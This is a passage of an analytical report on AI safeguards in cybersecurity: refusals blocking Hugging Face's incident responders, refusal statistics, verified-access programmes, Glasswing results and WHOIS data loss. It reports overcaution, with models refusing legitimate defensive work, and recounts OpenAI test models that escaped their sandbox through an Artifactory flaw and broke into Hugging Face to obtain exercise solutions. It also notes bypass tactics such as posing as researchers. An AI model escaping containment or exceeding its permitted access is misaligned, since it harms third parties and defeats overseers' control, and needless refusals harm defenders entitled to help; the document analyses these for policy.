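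### What the refusals cost

The comparison of hours with days is between AI analysis and analysis by hand, so it measures the time the team saved by using GLM-5.2, not the time it lost to the refusals. The team lost the time it spent on blocked requests and on getting another model running. Bianco writes that the switch delayed the response, but neither he nor the company's disclosure gives the length of the delay. A company with no other model would have lost far more time, because its staff would have had to do the days of work themselves.

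The refusals also came too late to explain the break-in. The agents got in through flaws in Hugging Face's own software, and the alert that should have woken somebody did not. Slow analysis can still do harm, since a thief can keep using a credential that nobody has identified as stolen. But no public evidence shows that the agents took anything more because Opus and Fable refused.

Hugging Face was better placed than almost any other victim to run its own model, because it hosts open-weight models and had the hardware and staff to run a large one at short notice. One commenter on the disclosure asked what small organisations without such machines should do, and another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four of Nvidia's Spark computers at modest cost. A small firm could also rent a copy running in a data centre, but could then no longer keep the stolen credentials in-house. Four days after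 the disclosure, Boudier (2026) published *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a guide to running an open model for defence, on Hugging Face's site. Such guides reduce the expertise a defender needs, but someone still has to follow them before the attack.

### The attacker was OpenAI's own system

On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the attack. It thought the attacker had either bypassed a hosted model's safeguards or used an unrestricted open-weight model, and that in both cases no usage policy bound the attacker. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test.

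OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws, to measure how well several models could hack, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. To find the upper limit of their ability, it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and left off the classifiers that protect the public version. The test environment had no direct internet connection, but the models could install software packages through an internal server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, Artifactory, and worked their way through OpenAI's research systems to a machine with internet access. By OpenAI's account, they then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the exercises and broke in to get them.

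OpenAI took days to connect the two events. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, after reading the disclosure, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 20 July it asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised it was looking at the same incident.

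The attacking system belonged to OpenAI, a lawful company that follows government instructions and in June had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. The case therefore doesn't fit the usual argument that rules bind defenders while criminals ignore them. A rule requiring developers to isolate their hacking tests more strictly would have applied to OpenAI and might have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that it had to strengthen containment and monitoring during tests, and accepted slower research while it repaired the flaws.

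The incident is also poor evidence that criminals already have abilities that safeguards deny to defenders, because criminals could not get the research prototype or switch off GPT-5.6's classifiers as its owner did. Evidence that attackers can turn to other models has to come from elsewhere, such as Bianco's account of state-sponsored hackers who moved to models they ran themselves.

Still, the safeguards blocked the responders before anyone knew who was attacking, and the log of a criminal gang's attack would have contained the same kinds of commands. OpenAI could lower its safeguards for its own test, but Hugging Face had no quick way to get Anthropic's lowered in an emergency. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its verified access programme.

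### How often models refuse defenders

One incident cannot show whether such refusals are common. Campbell and colleagues counted refusals among 2,390 requests that students sent to AI models while defending against professional attackers at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. The study used older models, namely Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3.

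| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 | 6.6% |
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| User claimed to be authorised | 21.8% |
| User made no such claim | 11.6% |

Users who wrote that they were authorised, or were on the "blue team" of defenders, got more refusals. To test whether the claim itself was the cause, the researchers had a model remove it from those requests and leave the technical content alone. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. In their example, a student wanted to train a competition team with a program that tried default passwords on every web application on a network. Llama refused this request but answered a version that mentioned a "challenge"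 and improving skills.

The models seem to have refused requests whose meaning was close to something harmful, whatever the exact wording. When the researchers tried to predict refusals from a request's words and claims of authorisation alone, they scored 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A program that used a numerical representation of each request's whole meaning scored 0.83. The models refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" and 11.2% of the rest, but the overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained such words. Most refusals must therefore have been of requests without them.

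Some of the most quoted numbers are based on little data. The models refused half of the requests that combined an attack word with a claim of authorisation, the highest refusal rate in the study. The published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests, about five of which were refused.

The method of counting also inflates the rates. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "I'm unable to" or "could be misused for", so it could count an answer that helped the student but added a warning as a refusal. When three of the researchers read 200 answers, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the program had counted 50%. The researchers therefore treat their rates as upper bounds. The same correction can't be applied directly to the 12.2%, because a sample in which the program counts 50% refusals cannot be typical of the whole set.

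The study does not show whether refusals made anyone less secure. Its methods mention comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but its results include no such comparison. Each conversation was a single question and answer, so the data also omit cases where a student reworded a request and got help on the second attempt. Campbell and colleagues worry that an automated defensive agent could not reword a refused request and would fail silently. That depends on how the agent is built, since its owner can program it to try another model after a refusal.

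Hugging Face was analyzing logs, the one category with no refusals, when Anthropic's models blocked it. This is most likely because Hugging Face was submitting the attack commands themselves, while a student who asks how to search a log uses harmless words. Safeguards have also changed since 2024. Anthropic deliberately gave Fable 5 a wide margin of blocked requests, so it could well refuse more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

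The evidence on 2026 models is anecdotal. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that the team behind OpenWorker, an open-source agent program, asked AI models for a security review of its own code. Fable 5 refused, and GPT-5.6 Sol listed possible lines of attack before refusing to go further. The team finished the review with the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Better figures would be easy to collect, and Bianco recommends that security teams record how often their models refuse. If several teams published their counts by model and type of task, outsiders could compare how often current models refuse real defensive work.

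### Why the text does not show who is asking

A responder who finds a scrambled command on her company's server might ask a model to decode it. An intruder who has copied the same command from another hacker and wants to learn how it works could send an identical request. A classifier that has only the text must treat the two requests alike, because the text doesn't show who owns the server or who has permission to investigate it.

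More training cannot solve this. If one in a hundred people who send that request is an attacker, the classifier can either refuse them all, which stops one attacker and blocks 99 defenders, or answer them all. Longer context sometimes helps, because few intruders have a victim's complete security log. But a determined attacker can invent context, and a rushed responder may not provide any.

A claim of authorisation helps little because anyone can type it. Campbell and colleagues consider it a failure that models do not take such claims into account, and for an honest user it is. But they also note that attackers often pose as security researchers to get past safeguards. If attackers claim authorisation more often than defenders, who may not think to mention it, it is reasonable for a model to treat the claim as grounds for suspicion. The remedy is proof of authorisation from outside the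 conversation.

An AI company knows which account sent a request, but an account can fall into the wrong hands. In October 2026 intruders breached the console of OpenCode, a coding tool that works with models from several companies. Poireault (2026) reported in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* that the breach may have exposed customers' API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer to a hosted model. Someone using a stolen key looks like the customer it belongs to, so if the AI company had relaxed its safeguards for that customer, the thief could benefit too.

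### Judging the request by its content

If the company cannot establish who is asking, it can still consider what an answer would do. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers ignore the stated purpose of a request and weigh how much an answer would help attack against how much it would help defence. Most of the researchers work at the AI security company Irregular, and the UK AI Security Institute paid for part of the research. The researchers found that three leading models refused one request but complied with another that asked for the same actions after a different opening.

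Their framework rates each request on five properties:

- **Offensive action contribution:** how much of an attack the answer would complete.
- **Offensive risk:** how much harm that attack could do, and how likely it is.
- **Technical complexity:** how much expertise the answer contains, and so how much it could give an attacker who lacks skill.
- **Defensive benefit:** how far the answer could improve the protection of the user's systems.
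- **Expected frequency:** how often legitimate users make such requests.

A series of requests about one program illustrates the first property. Scanning the program for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and scanning it for common security flaws contributes a little. Writing working exploits for those flaws contributes substantially. If the model also finds vulnerable targets on the internet and runs the exploits against them, it carries out nearly the whole attack.

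The developer turns the ratings into a policy. The strictest example that Linder and colleagues give allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. More permissive versions use all five properties, so a developer could, for instance, allow a riskier request that defenders make every day. The method also separates requests that existing catalogues of attack techniques group together. One such request is about making a script run whenever a user logs in to Windows, which is routine work for an administrator. Another is about making software load whenever a Cisco network device starts. The specialists rated the second as riskier, more specialised and less common among legitimate users.

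By these standards, the models should have answered most of Hugging Face's requests. Linder and colleagues rate searching a network log for intrusions as a significant defensive benefit, and explaining a command that somebody has already run usually adds little to a new attack. The request for a list of every credential in the log is harder to classify, because a thief with stolen data would want the same list. The frequency rating could also count against responders, because few organisations ever need to decode thousands of attack commands, although those that do need it urgently.

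The proposal has other weaknesses, several of which Linder and colleagues acknowledge. Specialists assigned the ratings by hand and sometimes disagreed, for example about how much expertise it takes to extract data from a Windows password database. A company handling millions of requests would need a classifier to assign the ratings, and the classifier would make mistakes too. The framework also rates one request at a time, so an attacker can divide an operation into harmless-looking pieces. Linder and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 as an example, and want developers to add controls that cover multiple requests. They also suggest giving verified users more latitude, which would make the response depend partly on who is asking again.

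### The "safety penalty" and its remedy

Bianco, who coined the phrase "safety penalty", argues that security teams have handed the thinking part of their work to a few AI companies because building leading models would cost too much. Until recently, he writes, hosted models were far enough ahead to justify the occasional refusal. By August 2026, he thought open-weight models had closed most of the gap while the newest hosted ones, such as Fable, had tighter safeguards, so defenders were increasingly accepting restrictions without getting a better model in return.

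He also thinks attackers seldom need to trick a hosted model, since they can choose an open-weight one with fewer restrictions or remove the safety training from another. His remedy is "operational sovereignty", meaning the security team decides what its AI may do. A team can do this by keeping the fallback he recommends, or by using a model that does not refuse at all.

If open-weight models are nearly as good as hosted ones, a team that has prepared one loses little by switching to it, so the penalty is mostly the work of preparing it. If hosted models are still well ahead on difficult work, refusals hurt defenders more, but attackers who rely on open-weight models are also using weaker models.

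Following the advice to use a model that never refuses carries risk. Bianco concedes that safeguards can help keep agents in check, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running with their refusals reduced. The risk is small when a responder asks such a model to explain a log, because a person reads the answer, but it is greater when the model runs as an agent with access to a company's network.

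### Company safeguards and legal pressure

Anthropic's own safeguards blocked Hugging Face, and no law required the company to refuse incident responders. Commentary often blurs the difference between company safeguards and legal requirements. Telkom University's *AI Safety Regulations in the U.S. Could Give Hackers an Edge* (2026) has "regulations" in its title but attributes the refusals to the AI companies' own safeguards.

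Legal pressure can still influence what a company chooses. Anthropic had widened Fable 5's classifier to get the export controls lifted, and Hugging Face's team met the refusals within about two weeks of the model's return, so some of them may have resulted from the June order. But Opus, which the order never covered, refused too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out two years before the order, refused the students' requests at three times the rate of Llama, although Anthropic and Meta were subject to the same American law. Differences that large suggest that the companies' own judgement was the main cause.

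Anthropic could settle part of the question by running the same defensive requests through Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the change. A large rise in refusals would show how much the government's pressure had hurt defenders. If the rise were small, the company would be the right target for complaints about the refusals.

Even without a law, AI companies also have reason to be cautious, because they get the blame when their models help criminals, while users bear the harm of wrongful refusals. Competition gives companies a reason to refuse less. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reported fears that American safeguards would drive security customers to Chinese rivals, and Hugging Face had just shown how quickly a customer can switch.

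Legislation could do more damage by removing the defenders' fallback. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* that the United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI at the time. A ban that covered GLM-5.2 would have forced Hugging Face's responders to either break the law or read 17,000 events without a model of that quality. Attackers who had already downloaded the model's files would still have had them.

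## Access for vetted security teams: Project Glasswing and similar programmes

Hugging Face's responders had no quick way to prove to Anthropic that the servers they were investigating were their own. Verified access supplies that proof in advance, because the AI company checks who a customer is and what work it does before relaxing some safeguards for that customer's account. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer it, and they changed their programmes repeatedly during 2026.

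### How the programmes work

Anthropic chose the first participants in Project Glasswing itself. On 7 April 2026 it announced that Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and seven other organisations would join it in securing important software with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public (Anthropic, 2026). Roughly 50 organisations had access at first. On 2 June Anthropic offered access to about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

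Security professionals outside Glasswing could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. In October Anthropic merged the two schemes into three tiers, as Drew Todd of SecureWorld reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI*, and moved Glasswing members into the top one. All three tiers now include Mythos models but permit different uses of them.

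Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how to apply for access. An administrator applies for an organisation, while independent researchers, volunteer maintainers and bug bounty hunters apply for themselves. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants describe their security work and confirm that they protect their accounts, for example by using multi-factor authentication and replacing access keys at least every seven days. These precautions limit what an intruder could do with a stolen key.

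The middle tier, Red Team Access, is for people who test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. An in-house team has to document its company's security programme, for instance with a current security certificate, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show competence through certifications, public research or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews every applicant for the top tier together with the US government.

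OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key, and identity verification includes a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

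| Tier | Who can apply | Work it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
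| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations, governments | Incident response, malware analysis, checking that patches work |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses only | Advanced authorised testing, controlled research on flaws |

Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and anything that causes physical damage. OpenAI limits members to systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Neither company can see whether that permission exists, so both depend partly on the customer's word, although they have verified the customer's identity. Anthropic also keeps members' data to look for misuse, with exceptions for some organisations. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI concedes that its checks will not prevent all misuse.

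### What Glasswing found and what got fixed

Outsiders can measure only the open-source part of Glasswing, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products without adding to Anthropic's public count. On a dashboard that it last updated on 2 November 2026, Anthropic gives these figures for all its models:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
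| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, without the outside check. Maintainers had released fixes for about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counts far fewer fixes. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), its researcher Patrick Garrity found 217 flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, the public register behind the dashboard. By his count, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes since early September.

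Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the two counts measure different things. Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, while the 217 includes only those labelled "fixed" in the ledger. The choice of count also affects the trend. Garrity (2026) noted in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches, so by the company's measure maintainers fixed 208 more flaws in the period for which VulnCheck counts 15. That is still very few compared with the nearly 12,000 new findings.

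Garrity also misreads the ledger's more than 1,600 duplicates as evidence that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic held back its reports. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a duplicate is an entry that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates therefore suggest that the total of 37,966 also contains repeats. Garrity's September analysis supports his worry better, because he found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

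Anthropic's headline accuracy of 94.2% covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total, and the firms gave priority to those that looked most serious. The figure also includes real bugs that the maintainer already knew about or will not fix. Claude's severity ratings are doubtful too. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

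Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic this autumn. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Stenberg examined 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. The other nine were still awaiting a decision. Of the 25 he had judged, 24% were real vulnerabilities. VulnCheck attributes these reports to OSS Scanner, a free service through which Anthropic sends findings to projects that ask for them, without human review. The lack of review explains much of the gap between 24% and 94%, and shows how much work reviewers had been saving maintainers.

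The evidence about the partners looks better, but it comes from Anthropic and the partners themselves. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Anthropic reported in May that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Mythos Preview had helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The transfer is one of the few losses that anyone has credited restricted access with preventing. Responding to the same report in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Bruce Schneier complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic would not release the details behind its claims.

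### What Mythos added

Glasswing's results don't show how much the restricted model contributed, because partners also spent more money and effort looking for flaws. The research group Epoch AI tried to separate the model's effect from that of the extra spending in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a large, real jump in the ability to write exploits, which put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and well past OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But it could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice, because reported flaws rose at the same time as spending surged.

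A company outside Glasswing that wants to find flaws in its own code may get much of the benefit from a weaker public model if it spends enough. Mythos has a clearer advantage in turning a flaw into an attack, which defenders need for testing but intruders need more. The finding therefore supports checks on who gets help with exploits more than it supports the claim that everyone outside Glasswing was defenceless.

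### Why finding flaws is not enough

After a model reports a flaw, someone has to reproduce it, judge whether it matters, write a patch that breaks nothing else and release it, and users have to install the patch. Better models have sped up finding flaws much more than these later steps. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, and called its reviewers the bottleneck.

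Garfinkel and Dafoe's model can illustrate what happens if the defender's effort counts only the flaws it fixes. In an invented example, a program has ten flaws. The attacker finds five, and the defender finds five but has time to fix only two, which leaves the attacker an expected four usable flaws. If a better AI model helps the defender find nine, the attacker still has four, because the defender still fixes only two. If the attacker also gets the better model and finds nine, it has an expected 7.2 usable flaws. If the defender can fix eight, that falls to 1.8, even though the attacker keeps the better model.

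Access to a stronger model therefore helps most where one organisation, such as Palo Alto Networks, both finds flaws and has engineers to fix them. It helps a volunteer with 40 unread reports less, and a better scanner may even slow him down, since he has to read the false reports to find the true ones.

VulnCheck points out that attackers have used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the findings matter little. The low number could equally mean that maintainers fixed the important flaws before attackers learned of them. The count also excludes flaws that Anthropic has found but not yet made public.

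To support repairs, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and in August announced a $35 million fund. The fund consists of credits for using Claude, which can help to write patches but do not pay volunteers to review them. European software makers must also now report vulnerabilities under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The Next Web noted that these obligations began on 11 September, three weeks after Anthropic announced the fund.

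### Who is left out

Glasswing first gave access to large organisations. The think tank IAPS, in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, described it as limiting Mythos to "a few major technology companies". The October tiers greatly widened access, and an individual researcher with a passport and a paid plan can now apply for Defense Access and expect a decision in about two days.

Small firms still face more obstacles than large ones. From 15 December, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, which will be an obstacle for the many businesses in the British survey that had no two-factor authentication. A small testing company without an industry accreditation can get Red Team Access, but it needs a year-old business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These requirements are reasonable for anyone who wants help writing exploits,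 but they favour established companies.

Many small firms have no security staff and buy protection from a supplier, so the supplier's access matters more than their own. Both companies normally limit members to internal work. Anthropic lets suppliers apply for separate permission to serve customers, but not yet for products that let customers query the model directly. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described how suppliers could instead build Mythos into tools that return only a patch or an alert, so customers cannot ask for an attack. This is probably the best way to reach organisations such as dentists' offices and town councils, which are unlikely to apply for access themselves.

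Developers who use Anthropic's models through another company's software can be left with no way to apply for access. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security software complained that blocks had made the tool almost unusable. Anthropic had told the developer to apply through Cursor, but Cursor had no application form. Cursor's staff replied that they were working on it and would serve large corporate customers first.

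Volunteer maintainers qualify for Defense Access, and Anthropic scans some projects for free. But its *OSS Scanner* is for established, widely used projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. Projects that have fallen behind may have the most dangerous unfixed flaws, and they need people to fix those flaws more than they need scans.

Defenders outside the United States have the least certain access. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that a government could compel access. A European electricity operator that wants to use the top tier to test its control systems must pass a review involving a foreign government, even if its own government asked for the test. The June export order had already barred foreign members of Glasswing from a model that Anthropic had chosen to give them.

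### Refusals after approval

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that approved users can still be refused. In a September approval notice, Anthropic told a new member to expect occasional blocks on legitimate work while the safeguards matured. The programme's current page has the same warning. OpenAI says some safeguards can apply even in its Red tier. Neither company says how often this happens, so outsiders can't tell whether verification removes nearly all wrongful refusals or only half of them.

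Some of the inconsistency comes from how the programmes are designed. On most products, the safeguards stay in place after approval until an administrator grants access to particular people or projects, and a member using OpenAI's coding app also has to turn on a switch that is off by default. Blue membership reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 models, so a responder approved for malware analysis who picks the newest model gets the same refusals as the public. OpenAI also withdrew access from some individual members by mistake after a fault in its verification process, and asked them to apply again without guaranteeing approval.

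This leaves many ways for a team to be without access during an attack. Anthropic's two-day target is quick compared with export licensing, but the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted only four days. A team that applies after discovering an intruder will probably do its urgent work without access, so teams need to enrol, configure and test their accounts beforehand, as they would with a fallback model.

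Graham Helton, who attacks systems with permission for a living, complained in April when Claude's new safeguards blocked him. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) argues that AI agents greatly speed up authorised attacks. Verification answers this complaint for organisations, which can now apply for a tier that allows such work. Independent testers cannot apply for either company's offensive tier.

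### The case for wide release

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, wants companies to release their best hosted models to everyone, monitor them for abuse and respond quickly. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. He says they also have more to gain, because skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation without AI. Attackers who want AI can take an open-weight model and strip out its safety training, so he thinks few will rely on hosted models, where staff may catch them.

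His point about attackers is only partly right. The person who used Claude Code for extortion in 2025 relied on a hosted model, and Anthropic stopped the operation too late for the victims. Saxe's remark that the sky has not fallen fairly describes the first half of 2026, but it cannot show what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without restrictions.

Anthropic replies that Glasswing gave defenders time to repair important software before similar models became public or reached criminals. This head start helps only if defenders use it while attackers still lack an equal tool.

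Saxe wrote in July that open-weight models were "only a few months behind" the closed ones, and Bianco thought in August that they had closed most of the gap. Neither gave a measurement. Epoch AI's result implies a longer wait before open-weight models match Mythos Preview at writing exploits. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April, other leading models would reach its level around November 2026, and open-weight models three to six months behind those would reach it between February and May 2027. This rough estimate assumes steady progress and a lag for hacking like the one Saxe describes, and one unusually strong release could shorten the wait.

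The head start was probably real and may not have ended. By November, though, open-source maintainers had fixed only 629 of the flaws Anthropic reported. The reply to Saxe is weak for these maintainers, because the extra time did little good without people to use it. It is stronger for the large partners, which could repair their own code, but they have not published enough to show how much they repaired.

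Saxe and Anthropic are also closer than they were in April. Anthropic now offers Mythos models to any defender it can verify and keeps records to detect abuse, which is most of what Saxe asks for. They still disagree about whether defenders should have to prove their identity, and whether help with exploits needs a stricter check than help with repairs. A two-day wait for an identity check seems a small burden. Saxe has a good answer on both points, which is that anyone can use open-weight models without a check, and that answer will get stronger as those models catch up.

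He adds that companies should fix the ordinary weaknesses that let most intruders in, such as old software with known flaws, exposed administration pages and missing multi-factor authentication. Access programmes do not prevent companies from doing this today.

### The executive order and its clearinghouse

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers to offer the government and "trusted partners" early access to models, and explicitly disclaims any mandatory licensing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It gives defenders no right to any model. Under the voluntary process, the government may have a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. A hospital that is a trusted partner might therefore get a model before the public does, but up to a month later than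 if the developer had given it to the government and all partners at once. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used different powers to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic's models, so the disclaimer gave defenders little security. The government's reviews of top-tier applicants probably affect access more than the order does.

The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with industry and the operators of critical infrastructure. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* lists its tasks: coordinating the search for flaws so that teams do not interfere with each other, checking that the flaws are real, deciding which to fix first and distributing patches. These tasks address the bottleneck much more directly than another grant of access would. A maintainer might get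 one checked report instead of five unchecked reports of the same flaw. But a central list of unrepaired flaws would be a tempting target for intruders, and the clearinghouse cannot distribute a patch until someone has written it.

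## European privacy law and the loss of public domain-name records

Investigators who track fraudulent websites need records more than they need powerful AI models. They had long relied on WHOIS, the public directory of who registered each internet domain. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, most of the names, addresses and phone numbers in WHOIS disappeared from public view.

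The case is about data and involves no rule on AI, but advocates of exemptions for defensive AI cite it because detection software needs data and researchers have measured what investigators lost. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, writes in *5 Steps to Build Safe Harbor for AI-Driven Cyber Defense* that domain investigations went "from hours to weeks".

### How investigators used the records

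Registrars, such as GoDaddy, sell domain names, and a registry runs each ending, such as .com. ICANN, the nonprofit that oversees the system, used to require them to publish each buyer's name, postal address, email address and phone number, along with technical details such as the registration date.

Criminals often gave false details when they registered domains, but even these helped investigators. Phishers, who build fake login pages to steal passwords, buy domains in batches of hundreds so that they can switch to another when one is blocked. Weissinger, Piscitello and Wilson (2021), in *ICANN, GDPR, and the WHOIS*, explain that domains from the same group are likely to share a name, email address or phone number. An investigator who found one phishing site could search for others with the same details and block them, perhaps before they had any victims.

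Researchers built automated detectors on domain registration records. *From WHOIS to WHOWAS* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) searched 4,304 papers from five leading conferences and found 51 that used these records. Of these, 35 needed fields that registrars now hide, and eight of the 35 used them to detect malicious activity. Once a registrar replaces every customer's details with the same phrase, a program that groups similar records can put phishing domains in the same group as legitimate ones.

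### Why registrars hid more than the law required

ICANN published its instructions on 17 May 2018, eight days before the GDPR took effect. Registrars had to keep collecting contact details but withhold the personal ones unless the customer agreed to publication. They also had to provide an anonymous email address or web form for reaching the customer. The GDPR protects people, not companies, and ICANN's rule was meant for registrations linked to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). But ICANN let registrars withhold every customer's details, including those of American companies.

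Lu and colleagues measured how many registrars and registries hid customers' details, using 1.2 billion records that a security company had collected in 2018 and 2019. Because real contact details vary and hidden ones repeat, their program grouped similar records and counted those that fitted no group. Of 143 registrars and registries with many European customers, 124 were hiding nearly all of those customers' details. The researchers had enough data to check non-European customers at 88 of the 124, and 80 of the 88 hid those customers' details too. One large registrar explained that a week was too short to work out whose data the law covered. It also expected more privacy laws and thought that changing every record at once would save work later.

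Aaron, Chapin and colleagues (2021), in *WHOIS Contact Data Availability and Registrant Classification Study*, drew a random sample of 3,000 domains under .com and 22 other endings. They compared late 2020 with the months before the GDPR:

| What the public record showed | Early 2018 | Late 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's identity | 75.7% | 13.5% |
| A proxy service in place of the owner | 24.3% | 29.2% |
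| Details withheld by the registrar or registry | none | 57.3% |

The researchers estimate that the law required hiding the records for only about 11.5% of domains, a fifth of what registrars withheld. This assumes that companies own half of all domains, which the researchers could not verify because they could classify only 41% of owners. A company's record may also contain an employee's name, which the law protects. A more reliable finding is that two thirds of the withheld records had no European owner, registrar, registry or technical provider. Facebook, Microsoft and DomainTools, which supplies domain data to investigators, helped to pay for the study, though the researchers say sponsors had no influence on it.

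GoDaddy and Network Solutions are both American registrars with mostly American customers, but GoDaddy showed full details for 0.7% of its sampled domains and Network Solutions for 48%. Aaron and colleagues therefore blame ICANN's policy more than the GDPR. The law did give registrars a reason for caution, since Krebs on Security (2018) reported that violators could face fines of up to 4% of global revenue. Registrars risked no penalty for hiding too much. ICANN's chief executive, Marby (2021), maintained that the organization had preserved the system "to the greatest extent possible".

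### Investigations became harder

The main evidence comes from surveys by two industry groups, the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG) and M3AAWG, which fights spam and malware. In a 2018 survey, investigators said that registrars routinely refused their requests for hidden data. One respondent told M3AAWG (2018) that the change "devastates our ability to find all of the fraudulent domains" belonging to the same criminal.

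Weissinger and colleagues repeated the survey in 2021 and received 277 responses. Of the respondents, 94% said hiding the records made it harder to trace links between domains and the people behind them. About two thirds said they had become worse at detecting malicious domains, and 71% said responding to a threat now took longer than they considered acceptable. Most had found other ways to block attacks, but nearly three quarters had found no other data for identifying who was responsible.

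These are the opinions of people who chose to answer, probably only 7% to 11% of those invited. Those with complaints had more reason to reply, and a quarter of respondents were lawyers or intellectual property specialists, who often want an owner's name for a trademark dispute. Still, the answers are consistent with how respondents used the records. Those who used only technical data, which stayed public, reported much less harm than those who had to identify someone. When asked about malicious activity of all kinds, 41% said their ability to detect it had fallen, but 25% said it had improved.

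Defenders can replace some of the information they lost. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found registration dates for 62.4% of its phishing domains through official lookups and filled many of the gaps from lists of active domains and public logs of website security certificates. These sources help establish when a domain appeared, but they don't show which other domains its buyer owns.

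### Whether crime increased

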